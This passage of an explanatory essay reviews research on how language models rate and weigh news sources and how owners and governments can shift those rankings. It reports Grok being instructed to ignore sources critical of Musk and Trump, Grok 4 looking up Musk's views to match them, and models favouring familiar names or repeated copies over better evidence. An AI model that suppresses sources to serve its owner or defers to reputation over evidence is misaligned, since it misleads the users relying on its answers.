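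These correlations come from exam questions, job applications and forecasts, not judgments about sources, so we can't put 0.7 or 0.77 into the formula to calculate how many independent judges of newspapers there are. The nearest evidence is Carragher's comparison of which news outlets the AI systems cite. If two systems' rankings of outlets had only popularity with readers in common, the correlation between them should have been about 0.26, but the median was 0.65. The systems evidently share something besides a preference for popular sites, perhaps their training data or search indexes. But they may also have recognised the same good reporting, and this comparison can't separate shared errors from shared good judgment. To do that, researchers would need to test the systems on cases where it later became clear which sources had been right.

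## How well language models judge sources

Some researchers compare AI systems' ratings of outlets with those of professional assessors of news sites, which helps distinguish shared good judgment from shared mistakes. Others have changed only the name on a document, or asked chatbots about claims that fact-checkers had already found to be false. Language models are fairly good at recognising notorious sites but less good at combining sources, where a familiar name or a second copy of the same text can outweigh the evidence.

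### Ratings of news outlets

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, asked language models to score the credibility of news sites from 0 to 1. The 2025 revision of their paper covers 7,523 sites and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models received only each site's address, so their ratings depended on what they had learned in training. They could answer −1 if they had no information about the site.

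Yang and Menczer compared the scores with a combined rating from six human sources, including NewsGuard. On average, a model's ranking of the sites had a correlation of 0.50 with the human experts' ranking and 0.79 with another model's. If two models shared only what each had in common with the experts, their correlation would be about 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Much of the agreement between models therefore comes from something the experts don't share, which suggests that the models' errors about outlets are correlated, as they are on exams and in forecasts.

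Little-known sites often got no rating. Only 3,077 of the sites, or 41%, got a rating from all nine models, and the models declined more often as sites became less popular. Among models from the same company, larger ones tended to decline more, while smaller ones made more outright mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. But when the models did rate obscure sites, their ratings were not clearly further from the experts' than their ratings of popular sites. For a small-town newspaper, getting no rating may therefore be a bigger risk than getting a wrong one.

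Language models are evidently better at spotting conspiracy sites than at judging ordinary outlets with some faults. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the homepage text of 2,302 outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it considers unreliable, but they had more trouble with the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini called a third of those unreliable. Another rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, also has a middle category. The models agreed with its ratings for more than 90% of high- and low-credibility sites. Of the sites in the middle, GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable, Llama 3.1 66% and Gemini 1.5 Flash about half.

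Both studies found a political lean in the models' ratings. Among outlets that NewsGuard rates as reliable, the models Loru and colleagues tested wrongly classified right-leaning ones as unreliable substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Because this comparison covers only reliable outlets, the gap can't be explained by right-leaning sites being worse on average. Yang and Menczer found a liberal lean in all nine models they tested. Telling a model that it was a Democrat or a Republican raised its ratings of outlets on that side. Both studies treat human ratings as the standard, so if the rating services lean one way, the models' true lean could be larger or smaller.

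*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared three models' ratings of 47 American and German outlets with expert ratings and with surveys of people with different political views. The models' ratings were consistently close to the experts' and less close to the public's. On American outlets, all three models came closest to the views of people on the centre-left, while the results for German outlets were more varied. The match with experts looks better than in Yang and Menczer's study, perhaps because outlets that survey respondents can judge tend to be well known.

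All of these models are old by now. Yang and Menczer's date from 2024, and Neves and colleagues used freely downloadable models such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, which are much weaker than the systems behind today's leading chatbots. Newer tests mostly examine how a system uses sources instead of asking it how credible they are. That is probably the better approach, because a model's answers can differ from its behaviour. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) compared the kind of source a model called more credible with the kind it followed when two sources conflicted. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model significantly favoured one kind when asked and the other in practice.

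### Invented sources and repeated claims

A source preference is a model's tendency to favour an item because of who published it, when the content is equally good. Schuster and colleagues measured this in 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They invented both the facts and the sources so that the reputations of real outlets wouldn't affect the results. Each prompt contained two tables about a fictional person, building or event, and the tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. The models couldn't have learned the right answer in training because the subjects were fictional. Each model had to choose option A or option B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each.

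They defined the source preference (SP) for a pair of tables as:

SP = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

Suppose a model gives date A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source, and 75% when the prompt attributes A to a civil registry and date B to a social media user. The model's preference for the registry is then 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any preference for A that is unrelated to its source. Models also tend to favour whichever option comes first or last, so Schuster and colleagues ran each of their 7,440 pairs in both orders.

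Every model preferred a table with a named source to one without. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, and most slightly preferred a newspaper from the same place as the subject of the question. The newspapers were fictional, so a name like "The [place] Herald" was enough to give a source an advantage over a private person.

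Repetition was enough to overturn this order. When the prompt showed a social media user's table twice, every model switched to favouring it over the government's single table. The average shift was 30 points, although the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. When two different users each had their own copy, the shift was 34 points. But when one table carried both users' names, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government. The models responded much more to the number of copies than to the number of users behind them. Alvin Goldman's argument about second opinions supports nearly the opposite approach, because a second witness may add evidence that a second copy can't. Search results often contain copies, since many sites reprint the same press release or news agency report. If twenty business sites carry the plant owner's statement about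 the leak, a model could give it more weight even if nobody planted the copies for that purpose.

Instructing models to assess the sources and disregard repetition reduced its effect, but usually didn't restore the original order. Extra training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer the same way whether or not a table appeared twice. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the model's original preferences. It also worked for government and social media sources, although the training had used only newspapers and named people.

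The experiment was deliberately artificial, in that the models had to pick an option without reasoning step by step and worked from bare tables instead of articles. When they could reply that the question couldn't be answered, most seldom did, although two contradictory tables give no way of knowing which source is right. Schuster and colleagues don't claim that the order is correct. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but point out that special interests can capture an institution, and that members of a marginalised group may be more credible than officials on some subjects.

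### The same story under another name

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories with the same meaning. The two stories in each pair carried the names of different real outlets, and the models had to say which story had the higher journalistic standards. Larger models generally had stronger preferences among outlets, and models with strong preferences largely agreed with each other, including models from different companies.

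Khan and colleagues then tested the models on real articles from AllSides, a website that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. For each of 3,855 events, a model had to choose one of three articles. Showing the outlets' names changed the choices substantially and added to an existing skew against the right-leaning articles. When the researchers swapped the labels so that right-leaning articles carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets, the models still tended to choose those names. Some of what looks like political bias in a model's choice of news may therefore be a preference for particular outlets. Telling the models not to favour any source did little and sometimes made the imbalance worse.

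Some of these preferences are sensible. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when the paper was about health, but in only 19% when it was about computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. The topic mattered less for news outlets, perhaps because most newspapers cover many topics.

Other preferences are hard to justify. Some models favoured accounts with fewer followers, though none of the 13 models in Schuster and colleagues' study did. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age depending on whether the prompt gave it in years or as a founding date, although both contain the same information.

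It isn't clear where the preferences come from. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for outlets' names alongside the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared with the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often and ranked high, so simple word association doesn't explain the results. Later training seems to matter, since two models built on the same version of Llama but trained differently afterwards had markedly different preferences. A developer could therefore change which outlets its model favours, perhaps unintentionally, without replacing the original training text.

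### Worse items from favoured sites

When a model prefers one of two versions of the same story, it does readers little harm, though the publisher of the other version may object. The preference does more harm if it outweighs a real difference in quality. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in live web searches for products, hotels and academic papers. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which are much closer to current products than the models in the rating studies.

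Each of the 4,822 requests had specific requirements, such as a maximum price. Another language model checked which requirements each search result met, without seeing the source's name or address. On a sample of results, its judgments matched those of human reviewers about as well as the reviewers' judgments matched each other. Song and colleagues also rotated the results so that each appeared in every position on the list.

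Researchers looked at which results a model chose when different sites offered results that met the same requirements, and classed each site as preferred, avoided or neutral for that model. The models mostly preferred the same sites. Only two of the 12 sites that came up most often were preferred by one model and avoided by another. All 12 models preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, a similar retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

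They then paired results so that one met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the model selected only one of the two.

| Site of the worse item | Site of the better item | Median share of cases in which the worse item won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 2% |

The middle row shows roughly how often models pick the worse item when neither site has an advantage. A better item was more than three times as likely to lose when it came from a dispreferred site. The site's name may not be the only cause, because preferred sites might also have had clearer descriptions or other merits that the requirements didn't capture. To check, Song and colleagues swapped the source labels on pairs of equally good items. For every model and in all three kinds of search, an item did better under a preferred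 label, by 2.5 to 65 percentage points, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Hiding the names and addresses also weakened the preferences. So the name has an effect of its own, but other differences probably contributed to the 68% too.

In a further experiment, Song and colleagues showed how such a preference can arise without anyone intending it. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, and attached the name of an invented shop to the better one 80% of the time. When the models later had to choose between equally good products, they picked that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time. When the name was on the better product half the time during training, the models showed no preference. The researchers used the same method to remove the models' existing preference for Amazon over three rivals. If commercial training works similarly, a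 model could come to favour a famous newspaper because people often preferred answers based on its articles. It might then go on favouring the paper even when a rival's article was just as good.

Models also used the source to fill in missing information. When a product page gave no price, some justified choosing a preferred shop on the grounds that it usually had low prices. That is a reasonable guess, but it should stop mattering once the price is given. When Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both products, the preference weakened in all five models they tested, but by very different amounts. The preferred shop's share of selections fell by 28 percentage points for Tulu 3 8B and by 3 points for Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model, where it stayed above 90%.

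Telling the models that the website had no bearing on the price changed almost nothing. Telling them that the shop they didn't prefer was usually cheap lowered the preferred shop's share by 7 to 23 points, but this only counters one prejudice with another, and someone has to know in advance which shop the model undervalues.

These figures don't transfer directly to news. It is easy to check whether a hotel has a swimming pool, but there is no equally simple way to check whether an investigation of a chemical leak contains everything it should. It is therefore harder to measure how often models favor a more famous outlet over a better-researched report.

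### Statistics that cannot be right

A source can also gain influence by looking rigorous. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the others. It gave either a number alone or a number with a plausible method and statistics, which were either valid or impossible.

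In one example, the source claimed a retention rate of 75% from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. The interval is 0.06 percentage points wide. With a simple random sample of that size, its width should be about:

2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

The reported interval is therefore nearly 60 times too narrow. When the models reviewed this kind of claim on its own, they found the specific flaw at least 95% of the time.

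To see whether they used that ability when combining sources, Pradhan and Goley measured how far the dissenting source pulled a model's estimate:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) ÷ (dissenter's estimate − average of the others)

The dissenter's influence is 0 if the model's estimate matches the others' figure and 1 if it matches the dissenter's. Adding impossible statistics to a plausible method raised that influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. In one case, the dissenter put the figure at 49% and the others put it at about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the narrow interval was suspicious, then settled on an estimate of 52% to 55%, which puts the dissenter's influence between 0.82 and 0.91.

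Jargon from the wrong field had little more effect on the models than a bare claim. In a marketing example with a subtler error, no model detected the error in isolation more than 23% of the time, so they failed there partly because they lacked the ability to spot it. The confidence interval example is a clearer case of models failing to use an ability they have.

A general instruction to evaluate the sources critically had no meaningful effect. A checklist naming the exact flaws made some models rely less on the impossible statistics, but also less on the valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism. That description seems too harsh for GPT-5.4, because the dissenter's influence on it fell by 0.22 when the statistics were impossible and by only 0.04 when they were valid. But a user would already have to know the flaws to write such a checklist.

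People have similar weaknesses. Pradhan and Goley cite an earlier finding that meaningless equations make research look better to non-experts. The deference view depends on whether AI systems make fewer such errors than readers would on their own.

### Foreign propaganda and imitation newspapers

The US public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard made a comparison of this sort in July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions based on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. For each story, one question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a Ukrainian monastery, one question asked why Ukraine had bombed it. NewsGuard put the questions to six chatbots with web access, and NPR collected the results from four search engines.

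On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time, and they failed less often than ordinary search results. For this comparison, NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the false story at all, and a page of search results as a failure if all the relevant links repeated the story. This is lenient towards search engines, because a page with several false links and one accurate one would pass. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk them most of the time.

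In some failures, the models misjudged sources. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a nonexistent report in the French magazine *Le Point*. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine's branding. Meta AI said it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. Claude's unsuccessful answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones, which suggests that poor sources contributed to the errors.

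The test used only fifteen stories, and Google objected that people rarely ask such questions. NewsGuard supplied the stories and the fact-checks that NPR used for scoring. It has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells its ratings, including through a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows them inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But NewsGuard gains little from a finding that chatbots already judge sources fairly well, so its involvement is less of a reason to doubt this result.

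A study by Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, seems to point the other way. The company asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), 35% of the answers to foreign-policy questions cited state-controlled media such as China's *Global Times* or Russia's RT. But a chatbot can cite an outlet without repeating its falsehoods. It might reasonably cite the *Global Times* for the Chinese government's position, for example, if it attributes the position to the government. NPR found that AI answers cited state-linked media at about the same rate as ordinary search results.

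How well AI tools judge sources also depends on which sources are available. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), a NewsGuard audit, tested 11 AI tools with ten false claims favourable to China. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to differences in the sources and systems available in each language. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whom NPR interviewed, also found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

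Many places in the United States have few reporters to cover local elections. Political groups have set up sites there that look like local newspapers, which critics call "pink slime". Before the midterm elections, NewsGuard's analysts asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind. They published the results in *Politico Magazine* as *'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026). Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one answer labeled a site it cited as partisan. The text of 7.7% of the answers named a partisan site and no other source.

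The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, these figures are 7 and 17 answers out of 24, so small differences between chatbots mean little. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the left-leaning networks had also published much more in that period. NewsGuard built the questions around particular sites, so the overall rate of 48.2% doesn't measure how often voters would come across such sites when asking their own questions.

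This result suits NewsGuard's business much better than the one with NPR, so a check from someone else is useful. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported on a later NPR test of sites identified by VisionHeight, a digital security firm. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top of its answer and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) notes that ChatGPT cited sites from this network in 19 responses, about half of the total. Google's products avoided promoting them, according to Huo, so AI search does not inevitably promote such sites.

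Chatbots can do well against foreign propaganda and badly against imitation newspapers because the tasks differ. Each propaganda question involved a false claim that NewsGuard had already investigated. An article in the Kalamazoo Beacon could be accurate in every sentence and still mislead readers by hiding that its purpose is to promote one candidate. To notice this, a chatbot has to look into the publisher as well as the claim.

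The laboratory results suggest why that may not happen. The models Schuster and colleagues tested favoured made-up newspapers with plausible names, and two of the models Loru and colleagues tested often gave "local news" as a reason for rating a site as reliable. These were older models, so the connection is only plausible. AI search doesn't screen out machine-written pages either. *Synthetic Sources?* used detection software on the pages that four AI search tools cited, and classed about 16% of them as AI-generated. Such pages aren't necessarily wrong, but they are a cheap way to fill an imitation newspaper.

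### When reputation is a good guide

Reputation is a sound basis for choosing a source when it reflects a record on similar questions and no better evidence is available. Suppose the state agency and the local newspaper have disagreed about the river ten times, and later tests showed that the agency was right nine times. Without other evidence, the odds are 9 to 1 that the agency is right, and a chatbot should prefer it.

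Now suppose the newspaper publishes dated records which show that the agency took its samples upstream of the leak. If such records are 20 times as likely to turn up when the newspaper is right as when it is wrong, the odds in favour of the agency fall to:

9 ÷ 20 = 0.45

That is a probability of about 31% for the agency and 69% for the newspaper. A chatbot that went by reputation alone would still put the agency at 90% and might leave the newspaper out. Reprints of the agency's press release should leave the odds at 9 to 1.

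The experiments suggest that models make both kinds of mistake. In Song and colleagues' experiments, models often passed over a better item in plain view because of its source, and in Schuster and colleagues' experiments, models gave extra weight to copies. Either error could hurt the newspaper, whose evidence may appear on one page while the agency's statement appears on fifty.

Whether a good record is relevant also depends on the question. The *New England Journal of Medicine* deserves little deference on computer vision. An agency with an excellent record on water chemistry deserves less deference than usual when the dispute is about its own sampling, because it has an interest in the answer. A reputation based on fame is weak evidence of accuracy, as Google's own research showed with popular gossip sites.

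New and small outlets have the most to lose when models rely on reputation, because they have had little chance to build a record and that reliance can keep them from building one. If chatbots seldom cite a local newspaper, fewer people will read its investigations or follow them up, and fewer of its findings will get the confirmation that would improve its reputation. Song and colleagues warn that source preferences could grow stronger if models' selections feed back into training. The newspaper could then fall further behind even if the quality of its reporting didn't change.

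## Who can change the ranking, and who gains

A source can rise or fall in AI answers while the quality of its work stays the same. The company that runs a chatbot can rewrite the chatbot's instructions overnight. A government can set conditions on the chatbots it buys or permits, a publisher can sell its articles or withhold them, and outsiders can publish large numbers of web pages for a chatbot to find. These parties differ widely in how fast they can act and how much evidence they leave.

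### Grok's instructions

The best-known changes by an owner involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX. In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. Until then, the line excluded sources for their conclusions about two people, regardless of how good their evidence was.

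In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed another unauthorised edit and promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on. Few of its rivals published theirs, and The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* names only Anthropic as another company that did. The published prompts instructed Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

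A dispute about political violence led to the next change. In June Grok told a user that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be deadlier, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". On the evening of Sunday 6 July, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, xAI added an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". xAI also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as it could substantiate them. In the published prompt, xAI added that Grok didn't need to repeat the point about media bias to the user.

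An instruction like this counts against a whole class of sources, whatever their individual records. In the river town, it would give Grok a reason to discount the newspaper's view that the agency had taken its samples badly, but no reason to discount the plant owner's statement, which doesn't come from the media.

Two days later Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the line about political incorrectness. By 11 July the prompt told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and on 15 July xAI restored an earlier version that again allowed politically incorrect answers. This chronology comes from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, which also describes how the *Times* tested the effect of the edits. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation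 at the University of Chicago, under the prompts xAI had used on different dates. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt, citing a lack of neutral statistics. Under the July prompt, it said the left was associated with more violent incidents.

By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, mainly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). If 21 answers, the fewest that make more than half, moved right and 14 moved left, and each was equally likely to move either way, an imbalance at least that large would occur by chance about three times in ten. There is better evidence that the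 prompt mattered: a version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. The test measured Grok's positions and didn't count which publishers it relied on, so it shows only indirectly what the line about the media did.

Some edits immediately changed specific answers. The public radio station WUSF (2025) reports that Musk promised to "fix that by morning" after Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and that Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns.

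An owner can also gain influence without giving any instruction. In July 2025, users noticed that the new Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts before answering questions about abortion, immigration or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. It treated him as an authority on these topics, apparently because it had learned to associate its own name with his. The programmer Simon Willison, who was among those who reproduced the behaviour, posted xAI's explanation that, when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could match the company's position. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), a question that began "Who should one" support, instead of "Who do you", led to a longer answer with a range of sources. The behaviour lasted a few days, until xAI added an instruction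 to rely on independent analysis. The company said it was also working on the underlying model.

Publishing the prompts revealed much of this, but not all. xAI blamed the antisemitic posts partly on an instruction that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison pointed out that this text is missing from the history of the published prompts, which xAI was updating by hand. Changes made through training leave no public text. Since most rivals kept their prompts private, we can't conclude from xAI's long list of known edits that it interferes more than they do.

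The edits don't seem to have given Grok a lasting conservative slant. In a *Washington Post* test from June 2026, Grok still used left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). ChatGPT answered nearly every question with left-leaning arguments alone, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. The *Post*, which has a content partnership with OpenAI, used different questions from the *Times*, so the two tests can't show a trend. But they suggest that a short instruction does little to change a model's general outlook, even if it can change a particular answer overnight. The same may be true of sources, and an owner could probably suppress one troublesome newspaper more easily than reverse all the preferences a model has picked up in training.

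### An encyclopedia from the same owner

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes and revises. Musk presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers politically biased. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the articles. If Grok then cites Grokipedia, one company has supplied the source, the ranking and the answer. The citation looks like outside confirmation, but by Alvin Goldman's reasoning it adds little, because the article and the answer both come from Grok.

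*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared 1,000 Grokipedia articles with Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects, using a language model to sort nearly 600,000 citations into eight types of source. News made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's, while the share from academic work was about 2.7 times as large in Wikipedia. Together, the two supplied 70.1% of Wikipedia's citations and, by calculation from these figures, roughly 41% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia drew 4.9 times as large a share from user-generated material, such as social media posts and personal blogs, and 2.7 times as large a share from campaign groups, charities and think tanks. It also gave fewer references per 1,000 words, 21.8 compared with Wikipedia's 34.0.

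The gap in academic sources was especially wide in articles on history and society, where they made up 14% of citations in the average Grokipedia article and 36% in the average Wikipedia article. But on many topics, the two encyclopedias cited a similar mix of sources. Their mixes were nearly identical for Switzerland and the iPod, and among the furthest apart for the Holocaust and the American Revolutionary War.

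Mehdizadeh and colleagues stress that these categories describe the kind of source, not its quality. A government's census figures may be better evidence than a newspaper's summary of them. The sorting was also imperfect, since a second language model agreed with the first on 81.8% of a sample, and people often disagreed about the same difficult cases. The Wikipedia articles studied were heavily edited, so the comparison may be less favourable to Wikipedia for articles that volunteers have worked on less.

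None of this shows whether xAI told Grok to prefer certain sources or Grok simply used what its searches returned. There is some evidence of a political difference. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite a study by Mohammadi and Yasseri, who found that about a third of Grokipedia's entries closely resembled Wikipedia's. The rewritten entries on religion, history, literature and art cited news outlets further to the right than Wikipedia's did. Anyone can count these citations, but an outsider can't see how Grok chooses them. Wikipedia's rules for judging sources are public, and its editors argue about them in the open.

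Grokipedia can also affect the answers of competing chatbots. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia nine times while answering more than a dozen questions. OpenAI replied that its search aims to draw on a broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints. A reader who switches from Grok to ChatGPT to avoid Musk's influence might therefore still encounter some of it.

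### The US government as customer

Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, July 2025) uses federal purchasing to influence how language models behave. Its stated reason is that Americans will increasingly learn and get information through AI, and that ideological agendas make the output less accurate. Its main example is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it calls an "existential threat to reliable AI". It cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings when asked for pictures of them. Trump said publicly that Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

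Under the US executive order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admits uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that it doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the visibility condition by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents. The order also says that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

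In December, the Office of Management and Budget followed with guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It repeats the neutrality principle but drops the words "such as DEI", which had made DEI the only ideology named. Agencies must ask each vendor for its usage policy, its technical summary of the model, help for users and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for system prompts, tests for political bias, details of any changes to comply with state or foreign rules, and features that make a model cite its sources. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

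The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) goes further than the order in one respect. Under its contract clause, a system may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The order's rule for developers concerns judgments they build in on purpose, but this clause would also cover a slant a model picked up by accident. Contractors must test for bias, including with pairs of questions that differ only in political side, and give written notice before making changes likely to affect accuracy or neutrality. If they don't fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment. The clause doesn't yet apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories.

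None of these documents lists outlets that a model should trust or avoid. They would influence source rankings indirectly, through companies that adjust a model to avoid answers that officials might call ideological. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) warned that the order would encourage companies to censor their chatbots and compared it to China's approach. The *Washington Post*'s results suggest that the order hadn't moved ChatGPT's ordinary answers very far to the right by the following June, although agencies didn't have to update their purchasing rules until that March. The public can read the terms of these contracts, but the vendors' disclosures go to the agencies, so officials could learn how a chatbot handles conflicting sources without its users finding out.

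### Consumer law and chatbots' opinions

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, proposed to treat it as deception when a company distorts its AI system's answers to serve an undisclosed ideological aim (FTC, 2026). The proposal reaches beyond the AI systems that the government buys for itself. The agency reasons that consumers expect AI systems to aim for "truthful and accurate outputs", as quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). It singles out Colorado's law on AI discrimination, arguing that a company might alter its answers to comply with it. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws*, the proposal also counts developers' own policy preferences and their response to public pressure as possible motives.

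According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a company could avoid a violation by telling users clearly and repeatedly that its system puts some other aim ahead of what they would normally expect. Publishing Grok's instruction about media bias on a website for programmers would probably not have met that standard, so the rule could in principle apply to an owner of any political persuasion.

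In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because officials can't show that an answer is distorted without first deciding what an undistorted one would be. A plain duty to disclose instructions about sources would avoid much of this problem, since officials would only have to check whether the company had disclosed them. Comments on the proposal closed on 31 July, and the FTC doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

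A state official had already tried using consumer law over chatbots' answers to a single request. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' answers to a request to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI had put Trump last, according to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. Bailey said this contradicted "objective historical facts", citing Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem and the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states. He suggested that the companies might be breaking Missouri's law against deceptive business practices and might lose a federal legal protection for platforms that host other people's content.

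Bailey demanded all internal records on how the companies select, curate or censor inputs, which would include records about their choice of sources. An auditor might want much the same documents, but Bailey's complaint was that the chatbots had reached the wrong verdict on a matter of opinion. A company could most easily satisfy him by making its chatbot more favorable to one politician. Bailey, a Republican, was applying government pressure to chatbot companies. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* contrasts his letters with subpoenas from another Republican, the congressman Jim Jordan, who wanted to know whether the Biden administration had pressed 16 technology companies to censor lawful speech in their AI products. The FTC has also taken action against the rating firm NewsGuard.

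### China's rules on data and news

China regulates every generative AI service offered to its public. The main rules, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or harms national unity. Providers must take their training data from lawful sources and work to make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The government says the rules are meant to promote the healthy development of the technology and protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. Some of these requirements resemble the American language about truth and objectivity, but Chinese officials can enforce them against any provider, including one that sells nothing to the state.

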